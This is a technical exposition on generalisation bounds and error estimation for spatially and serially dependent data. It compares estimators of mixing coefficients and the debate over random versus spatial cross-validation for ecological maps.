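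Convergence in the limit does not bound the error for a given sample. Khaleghi and Lugosi give a finite-sample inequality, but it contains the unknown sum Σβ(m) and a constant that is at least 2³⁸, even with two bins and the shortest possible blocks. If Σβ(m) = 1, the inequality guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence only for samples of more than 500 trillion observations.

A better estimator could not remove this obstacle under the same assumptions. Suppose a process draws M independent values from a continuous distribution, outputs them twice in the same order, and then repeats this with M new values. If it starts at a random point in the cycle, the process is stationary and ergodic. A sample of N ≤ M consecutive observations never contains both a value and its copy, so it has the same distribution as independent data. Yet β(m) is at least ½ at every lag up to M, so Σβ(m) is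 at least M/2. Since M can be arbitrarily large, a valid 95% upper confidence limit on Σβ(m) would have to be infinite at least 95% of the time, even when the data are independent.

Rejecting a proposed rate of decay is easier. If the analyst assumes that β(m) ≤ γ(m) for a given summable function γ, the sum of γ limits the unknown sum in the error bound. Khaleghi and Lugosi construct tests of this kind and prove that they eventually give the right answer when the process has summable coefficients. A rejection is evidence against the assumed rate, but a test may fail to reject a wrong rate simply because the sample is too short.

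Khaleghi and Lugosi left open whether one could also estimate the sum of the φ-mixing coefficients, which condition on events that may be extremely rare. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (Yao, 2026) shows that one can. The estimator ignores conditioning events whose observed frequency is below a cut-off, and lowers the cut-off as the sample grows. Like Khaleghi and Lugosi, Yao proves only convergence and gives no error bar.

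### A generalisation bound with an estimated constant

Stronger assumptions make confidence limits possible. Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2024), in *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*, estimate individual β coefficients for Markov processes whose dependence on their starting point decays exponentially. Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, use an estimated constant in a generalisation bound.

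Their constant is the *pseudo-spectral gap* γ_ps, which measures how fast a Markov chain forgets its past. If the chain has the same law when run backwards, γ_ps = 1 − λ², where λ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the transition matrix other than the leading eigenvalue of 1. For M predictors and losses between 0 and 1, and for large enough N, Karagulyan and Alquier bound the gap between risk and training error by approximately

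√( 8 log(M/δ) / (Nγ_ps) ).

They describe Nγ_ps as an effective sample size. If the chain is Gaussian and its correlation falls as exp(−k/20), then γ_ps is 0.095. A million observations and a thousand predictors then give a bound of 0.029 at 95% confidence.

When the chain has finitely many states, the analyst counts transitions to estimate the transition matrix and calculates the gap from it. The estimate is unreliable if some state is very rare. With infinitely many states, estimation needs a specific model. Karagulyan and Alquier work out the autoregressive process Uₜ = aUₜ₋₁ + ζₜ, where the noise ζₜ is normal with variance 1. Here γ_ps = 1 − a² = 1/Var(Uₜ), so one can estimate it by the reciprocal of the average squared value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the relative error is at most

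(24/γ_ps^(3/2)) · √( (9 + 4 log(1/δ)) / N ).

For the chain above, this limit is 3.7 with a million observations, so the estimate could be wrong by up to 370% under the guarantee. Reducing the limit to 10% would take about 1.4 billion observations. The true error is probably much smaller than the limit, because the constant 24 is loose.

The bound still depends partly on the assumption that the unknown gap satisfies N ≥ γ_ps^(−1/a), where the analyst chooses a between 0 and 1 (this a is not the autoregression coefficient). Karagulyan and Alquier set a = 0.1 in their simulations of chains with 4 to 100 states, so a sample of 10,000 satisfies the condition only if γ_ps is at least 0.40. For larger samples, the bound with the estimated gap nearly matched the bound with the true one. The simulations show that the estimate works well in such chains, but they do not come with a useful confidence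 level, because with their chosen tolerance the exponent in the estimator's error bound is below 0.22 even for 10,000 observations.

### From sequences to images

All these estimators are for sequences. Counting patterns also works on a grid, because averages over a stationary ergodic field converge as the grid expands, but the number of patterns makes this difficult. Bradley's theorem rules out a coefficient for sets of unlimited size, so the natural quantity to estimate is the dependence between one retained pixel and the other 35. With only two bins per pixel, there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, joint patterns. The 6 × 6 grid can be placed in about 73,000 positions on the million-pixel image, and most of these overlap heavily in the ground they cover.

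Assuming a model reduces the problem to estimating a few parameters, but the resulting checks are only as reliable as the model. In the Ising model, one can estimate the attraction between neighbours from a single map and then check Dobrushin's condition. In a Gaussian field, the estimated covariances determine how far the retained pixels are from independence.

For thinning, the Gaussian check also relies on extrapolation. Under the exponential model with r = 20, two pixels 146 apart have a correlation of 0.0007. An estimate averaged over all pairs at that distance in the million-pixel image has a standard error of about 0.01, so the analyst can't distinguish 0.0007 from 0.02. If adjacent retained pixels had a correlation of 0.02, the bound on the coupling error for 36 sites would be about 0.08, three times the allowance of 0.025. The evidence for near-independence comes mostly from the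 shape of the fitted curve at short distances, where the correlations are large enough to measure.

### Fields that are only locally stationary

A single image cannot rule out stationarity by itself. Tiling the plane with any n × n image and shifting the pattern by a random offset produces a strictly stationary field, and the original image is one of its possible realisations. A test of stationarity therefore needs an additional assumption, usually that dependence fades over distances much shorter than the image's width.

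For example, if r = 20, each half of the million-pixel image is equivalent to about 200 independent observations, so the difference in average brightness between the left and right halves has a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations of the field. A difference of 0.5 standard deviations would be strong evidence against a stationary field with that range, but a stationary field with a range of 500 pixels could easily produce it.

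Kurisu weakens the assumption instead of testing it. Consider a field X_A on a square of side A. It is *locally stationary* if, for each relative position u in the unit square, there is a stationary field X_u such that

‖X_A(s) − X_u(s)‖ ≤ ( ‖s/A − u‖ + 1/A² ) · U,

where U is a positive random variable with some bounded moment. Near any location, the field is thus close to a stationary one, whose mean and covariance may change gradually across the map. If the correlation range increases steadily from 10 pixels in the west to 40 in the east of a 1,000-pixel image, it changes by only 1.5 pixels across a window 50 pixels wide. This differs from Young's division of a scene into regions with different ranges, where the change happens abruptly at known borders.

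Kurisu estimates a regression function that may vary with location by averaging over nearby sites with similar inputs. The sites may be irregularly spaced and denser in some areas than in others. The region must grow, though the density of sites may increase too. A narrow window limits the bias from gradual change but contains little information. In a field with r = 20, a window of 200 × 200 pixels gives only about as much information about a local mean as 16 independent observations. Kurisu's convergence theorems depend on windows that cover a shrinking share of the map but contain a growing number of correlation ranges.

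Local stationarity is no easier to verify than stationarity, because its definition concerns a sequence of ever larger maps, and any single map satisfies the inequality if U is large enough. Kurisu still needs dependence to decay with distance, and proves asymptotic results rather than finite-sample bounds.

### An alternative without probability

In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) object to the whole approach, arguing that assumptions such as independent sampling from a fixed distribution "cannot be verified even in principle", because the distribution is a theoretical construct and the analyst observes only data. The examples of the repeating process and the wallpaper field support a similar argument for dependent data.

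Raginsky and Recht instead treat learning as an optimisation problem and ask how much its solution changes when the data change. Their bounds have the form

error on new data ≤ error on old data + dissimilarity of the two datasets,

and hold for any two datasets, whatever process produced them.

Their simplest case is closely related to Kriging. Choose a kernel, which gives every function in a certain space a norm that measures its roughness, and predict with the function of smallest norm that passes through all the observed values. Let f_old be that function for the old data and f_all the one for the old and new data together. Then

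average squared error on new data ≤ D² · ( ‖f_all‖² − ‖f_old‖² ).

Here D² depends only on the locations. For one new site, D² is the minimum risk from the Kriging formula, c(0) − cₛᵀΣ⁻¹cₛ, with the kernel in place of the covariance function, and the inequality becomes an equality. Suppose the kernel is 1 at distance zero and 0.6 between an observed site and a new one. Then D² = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If the observed value is 1, the prediction is 0.6. If the new value is 1.4, the squared norm rises by 1, from 1 to 2, and the squared error is 0.64 × 1 = 0.64.

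The analyst can compute D² in the formula before measuring the new value, but the increase in the norm depends on that value. A numerical forecast of the error therefore needs a limit on how rough the complete map could be, and the observed part cannot guarantee one either. One can also add a probability model, as Raginsky and Recht suggest. If the field is Gaussian and the kernel is its true covariance function, the expected increase for one new site is 1, and the expected squared error is the usual Kriging variance.

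This approach does not replace most of the bounds for spatial data. Raginsky and Recht note that PAC-Bayes bounds and uniform bounds based on Rademacher complexity have no straightforward deterministic version.

Bounds with unverifiable assumptions are still useful for comparing ways to collect data. Under the exponential model, a larger area improves the estimate of the field's mean more than a finer grid does, for any range r much shorter than the image, so the analyst can choose between them without knowing r precisely. The ranking does depend on the form of the dependence. If haze shifts the brightness of the whole scene, neither option removes that error, and a photograph from another day is more useful.

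The bounds can also show that a confidence interval is too narrow, which requires even less knowledge of r. For the mean of the million-pixel image, the interval that assumes independence is fifty times too narrow if r = 20, and still about 25 times too narrow if r = 10. The strong correlation between neighbouring pixels is easy to measure, so there is good evidence that this interval is too narrow. A corrected interval is harder to justify, because it is valid only if there is no further dependence that cannot be detected from the image. Raginsky and Recht's objection applies fully to that assumption.

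## Which held-out data measure the error that a bound controls?

An analyst who cannot verify a bound's assumptions can still measure a predictor's error on held-out data. That error is an average over particular sites, so the choice of sites determines which risk it estimates. Ecologists and soil scientists have argued for years about how to choose them.

Most of them use *cross-validation*. The analyst divides the data into K parts, or folds, trains the predictor on all but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats until every fold has served as the test set. *Random* cross-validation assigns observations to folds at random. *Spatial* cross-validation keeps test sites away from training sites, either by making each fold a compact block of land or by testing one site at a time and removing all training data within a fixed distance (the buffer) of that site.

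### The case for separated blocks

Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, argue that random folds hide a common kind of overfitting. In one of their examples, a lizard has spread through a chain of islands from a single source, so neighbouring islands have similar populations. Climate also varies gradually along the chain. A flexible model can therefore use climate as a stand-in for location, even if climate has no effect on the lizard. The model does well on random folds because most test islands have neighbours in the training set, but it would fail in an archipelago with a different history. Checking the residuals for spatial correlation may not reveal the problem, because the model has fitted the spatial pattern.

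To test the remedy, Roberts and colleagues simulated species abundances on 100 landscapes of 50 × 50 cells, using four spatially correlated environmental variables. They fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to each landscape and compared its cross-validation error with its error on the other 99. Random folds underestimated the error on the other landscapes, while blocks and buffers gave much closer estimates. A buffer as wide as the correlation range of the residuals, about 10 cells, was enough. Blocks had to be substantially larger, presumably because test sites near the edge of a block still have training sites close by.

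The other 99 landscapes are new realisations of the same law, so this experiment measures the error that Young's bound controls. Roberts and colleagues accept that random folds may give fair estimates if the model will only predict within the area its training data came from. They also warn that holding out blocks can remove a whole range of environmental conditions from the training set. The model must then extrapolate, and the estimated error is too high for an analyst who only wants to interpolate.

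Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, argued this point with real data on forest biomass in central Africa. They averaged data from more than 190,000 inventory plots in five countries, containing 11.8 million trees, into pixels one kilometre wide, of which 28,225 remained after filtering. A random forest predicted biomass from nine satellite and 27 environmental variables. In the table, R² is the squared correlation between predicted and observed values.

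| Method | R² | Root mean squared error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation, 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial cross-validation, 44 clusters up to 150 km across | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training mean everywhere | – | 82 |

R² fell from 0.50 with no buffer to about 0.15 with a 50 km buffer, and to almost zero beyond 100 km. Biomass was spatially correlated up to about 120 km. A second random forest that used only each pixel's coordinates did about as well at every buffer width. Ploton and colleagues conclude that the satellite and environmental variables mainly identified where a pixel was. They could predict a pixel's coordinates from the same variables with an error of about 25 km.

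### Random sampling of the mapped area

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, start from a different target, the accuracy of a finished map, which they define as the average error over all N of its cells. Each cell has a fixed prediction and a fixed true value, so the only randomness comes from the analyst choosing validation sites at random.

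Let eᵢ be the loss at cell i and ē the average loss over the map. If I and J are two cells drawn independently, with every cell equally likely, then

E[e_I e_J] = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢeⱼ = ē².

The two sampled losses are therefore independent, however closely neighbouring cells resemble each other. If the first site falls in a badly mapped valley, the second is no more likely to fall there. Some validation sites may lie right next to training sites, just as some cells of the map do.

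Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies with the full number of sampled sites as the sample size. With 500 random sites, a classifier's observed error rate is within 6.1 percentage points of its error rate over the whole map, with 95% confidence. This holds even if the data are not stationary and their dependence does not decay with distance. Statisticians call this *design-based* inference. It works for any *probability sample*, in which every cell has a known, positive chance of selection. If the chances are unequal, the analyst divides each loss by its cell's chance of selection.

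The argument extends to training error. If the training sites are independent random draws from the map, their features and labels are independent draws from a fixed population of N cells. The classical bound then holds with map error in place of R(f), with no reduction in sample size for correlation. For a thousand candidate predictors and 500 sites, the gap between training error and map error is at most 0.10. But the guarantee covers only this map. In a strongly interacting Ising model, for example, a classifier that always predicts +1 may be correct at all but a few of the 500 sites and still fail on the next map.

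Wadoux and colleagues tested the validation methods on a region of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 km. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate the actual map error. They trained random forests on samples of 500 cells, 500 times for each of three sampling designs: systematic, simple random and clustered. A separate random sample of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates of the map error in every case. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the first two designs but too optimistic for clustered samples. Both spatial methods overestimated the error under all three designs, the buffer method severely.

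If 500 training sites are scattered at random over 1.5 million square kilometres, a map cell is on average about 28 km from the nearest one. The buffer had a radius of 350 km, so for a central test site it removed a quarter of the region. The method therefore measured the error at least 350 km from the nearest training site, and hardly any cell of the map is that far from one.

### Young's holdout simulations

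Young also used his simulated images to measure the difference between the two targets. He trained a decision tree on a random half of the pixels in one image, then measured its error on the other half and on five new images from the same distribution. The two errors matched at r = 1. As r increased, the holdout error fell and the error on new images rose, and at r = 70 they differed by about 2.8 percentage points.

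Young calls this gap "optimism", which is right if the aim is to classify new images. But the holdout figure is exact for the rest of the original image, because the test half contains every pixel that the tree was not trained on.

In a second experiment, Young trained the tree on the left half of an image and tested it in strips at increasing distances from the boundary. With r = 50, the optimism was 1.2 points at 7 pixels and roughly zero at 50 pixels. Young also describes the decline as close to exp(−d/r), where d is the distance, but that curve would leave about 0.5 points at 50 pixels. The experiment supports a separation of about one correlation range only as a rule of thumb for this classifier.

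The size of the optimism depends on the classifier. The true boundary between the classes is linear, so a linear classifier can learn it well even from a strongly correlated image, and Young notes that this classifier's optimism would be negligible. A decision tree divides the space of band values into many small boxes and gives each box a label. The label noise in these simulations is independent from pixel to pixel, so memorising it cannot help the tree classify neighbouring pixels, although Young attributes the tree's optimism to memorising spatially correlated noise.

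A likelier cause is that one image covers too few combinations of band values. At r = 70, an image estimates a band's mean only about as precisely as a dozen independent observations would. Its held-out pixels have much the same combinations as its training pixels, but a new image contains many that were rare in the tree's training data. The size of the optimism therefore depends on both the correlation range and how well the learner extrapolates.

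### What the corollary proves

In a corollary to his bounds, Young states that block holdout achieves the optimal rate if the separation is a large enough multiple of r log n. He also states that random holdout can make confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of about r.

Neither part explains the 2.8 points. The proof of the second part compares a standard error based on the number of test pixels with one based on the effective sample size. This comparison concerns the width of the interval, but optimism is a bias, and a linear classifier can have almost no bias even when its interval is far too narrow. The interval is too narrow only for predictions on new images. The ordinary interval from randomly chosen test pixels is valid for the error over the current map.

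The first part follows from the bound for a thinned grid, in which gaps separate the evaluated pixels *from one another*. Spatial cross-validation usually leaves the pixels inside the test block adjacent and puts a gap between the test block and the training data, where it has a different effect.

Suppose a test pixel is at least g pixels away from all the training data. Conditioning on the training data changes that pixel's distribution by β on average, where β is the mixing coefficient between the pixel and the training set. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected held-out error is therefore within β of the predictor's expected risk. If β = exp(−g/20), a gap of 92 pixels limits the bias to about one percentage point, however many pixels the analyst tests. The gap does not make the test pixels independent of one another, so the confidence interval must still use the effective sample size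 of the test area.

Young also responds to Wadoux and colleagues. He suggests that large separations penalise a classifier for differences between regions, and recommends scaling the separation to r instead of to the study area. This does not explain the result of Wadoux and colleagues, because their 350 km buffer was only slightly wider than the correlation range of biomass. Their estimates were too high because the test sites were far more isolated than the cells of the map.

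### Fixed test sites

Random validation sites are often unavailable. Weather stations stand where people chose to build them, and ships measure sea temperature along their routes. *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (Burt, Shen and Broderick, 2024) takes the validation sites as given and estimates the average error at a fixed list of test sites, such as the cells of a map or five cities. The paper assumes that each response depends on its location, its features and independent noise. It treats the underlying field as a fixed function, so the error it estimates is for the present realisation of the field.

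One requirement for a validation method is that its estimate converge to the true error at the test sites as validation data fill the region more densely. The ordinary holdout estimate, a plain average over the validation sites, can fail this requirement because it ignores where the test sites are. Suppose that 90% of stations are in lowlands, where a classifier's error rate is 10%, and the rest are in mountains, where it is 30%. The holdout estimate is then about 12%. If all the test sites are in the mountains, the true error is 30%, and adding more stations in the same proportions will not bring the estimate closer to it.

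One alternative is to use the loss at the validation site nearest to each test site. With a single test site, this relies on one noisy measurement, however dense the data become. Burt and colleagues instead average the losses at the k nearest validation sites. They prove that no rule for choosing k from the number of validation sites alone always works, because most new sites may be far from the test site, so the choice has to depend on the sites' locations.

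Averaging over all the test sites gives validation site n a total weight wₙ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimate is at most

Lρ_k + Δ √(½ log(2/δ)) · √(Σ wₙ²).

Here L limits how fast the expected loss changes with distance, ρ_k is the largest distance from any test site to its k-th nearest validation site, and Δ is the largest possible loss. The first term limits the bias from using losses at other locations. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality for a weighted sum, which applies because only the noise is random. Burt and colleagues choose the k that minimises this bound. The choice uses only the locations, so the guarantee still holds for the selected k.

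For one test site at the centre of a unit square with 8,000 evenly spread validation sites and L = Δ = 1, the 95% confidence bound is 1.36 using only the nearest site, 0.72 averaging over all 8,000, and 0.19 averaging over the nearest k = 256. The best bound shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many sites. Denser sampling of a fixed area therefore keeps improving this estimate, but would not keep improving an estimate of the risk on a new realisation.

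L is usually unknown, and Burt and colleagues set it to 1 when choosing k. They prove that the estimate still converges, but the numerical guarantee no longer holds. The chosen k also depends on whether the analyst measures distance in metres or kilometres. A classifier can also violate the assumption about L, because its expected loss may jump where the predicted label changes.

The experiments had mixed results. In one, the researchers used a model trained on flat prices elsewhere in England and Wales to predict prices in London. Ordinary holdout substantially underestimated the error because most of the validation sales were outside London, while both nearest-neighbour methods did reasonably well. For wind speed at Chicago's O'Hare airport, only the method with an adaptive k worked well. But for temperatures in five US cities, with partly simulated data, ordinary holdout was slightly better.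 Its bias was small, and it varied less because it averaged over 3,211 stations.

### Matching the folds to the map

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, similarly adapt cross-validation to the prediction area. Their preferred method, *nearest neighbour distance matching*, chooses folds so that the distances from held-out sites to training sites resemble those from map cells to training sites. The folds are close to random when the training sites are scattered at random, and more like blocks when the sites are clustered.

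Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with four arrangements of training sites: random, missing from some areas, clustered, and confined to a region outside the prediction area. Over 100 repetitions, distance-matched folds gave reliable estimates of the error for the first three arrangements, while blocks generally overestimated it. Random folds underestimated the error unless the sites were random. When the sites were confined to a separate region, all three methods underestimated the error, because no way of dividing the existing data can measure the error under conditions that the data do not contain. The estimates improved when the researchers considered only the *area of applicability*, where the predictor variables resemble those in the training data.

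Matching also helps to interpret the results from central Africa. The forest plots form dense clusters with large gaps between them, so neither R² = 0.53 nor R² = 0.14 necessarily describes the whole map. Ploton and colleagues measured how accuracy declines with distance from the plots and used this to map the expected R² at each pixel. One can average the squared error over the map in the same way. If half the pixels were close to a plot and half were more than 100 km from one, the overall error would be about √((56.5² + 82²)/2), or 70 tonnes per hectare. This assumes that accuracy depends only on distance, but the plots come from logging concessions, and forests outside them may differ in other ways.

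### Three targets

| Target | Suitable held-out data | What the estimate relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of this map | A random sample of its cells | Known chances of selection |
| The rest of this map, without a random sample | Existing sites, with folds or weights matched to the map | Errors that depend on distance or change gradually in space |
| A new realisation of the same law | Other images, or blocks well separated from the training data | Stationarity, and decay of dependence if the blocks come from the same image |
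| A region with a different law | Labelled data from that region | A representative sample there |

Young's bound and the other bounds on R(f) control the error on a new realisation. Other images measure this error better than held-out blocks from the training image, because blocks from one image share any haze that affects the whole scene.

Most of the dispute comes from comparing results about two different errors. Roberts and colleagues found that separated blocks gave better estimates of the error on new landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues found that random sites gave better estimates of the error on the same landscape, so both results can be correct.

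Random validation is valid for a map's average error if the test sites are a random sample of the map, so Ploton and colleagues are wrong to call it "inherently invalid in a geospatial context". Spatial cross-validation has a theoretical underpinning when the target is the error on a new realisation, because a wide enough gap limits the bias to β. Wadoux and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that it has none.

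Coordinates predicted biomass as well as 36 satellite and environmental variables did, which is evidence that those variables added little, whichever error one wants to estimate. Researchers disagree about whether the average error over a map is the right measure of its quality. Ploton and colleagues care about predictions far from any plot, and a low average error can hide poor predictions there if most of the map lies near the plots. A random sample can also be used to measure the error in remote areas if the analyst draws enough sites from them and reports their error separately, but this requires fieldwork to measure the trees at those sites.
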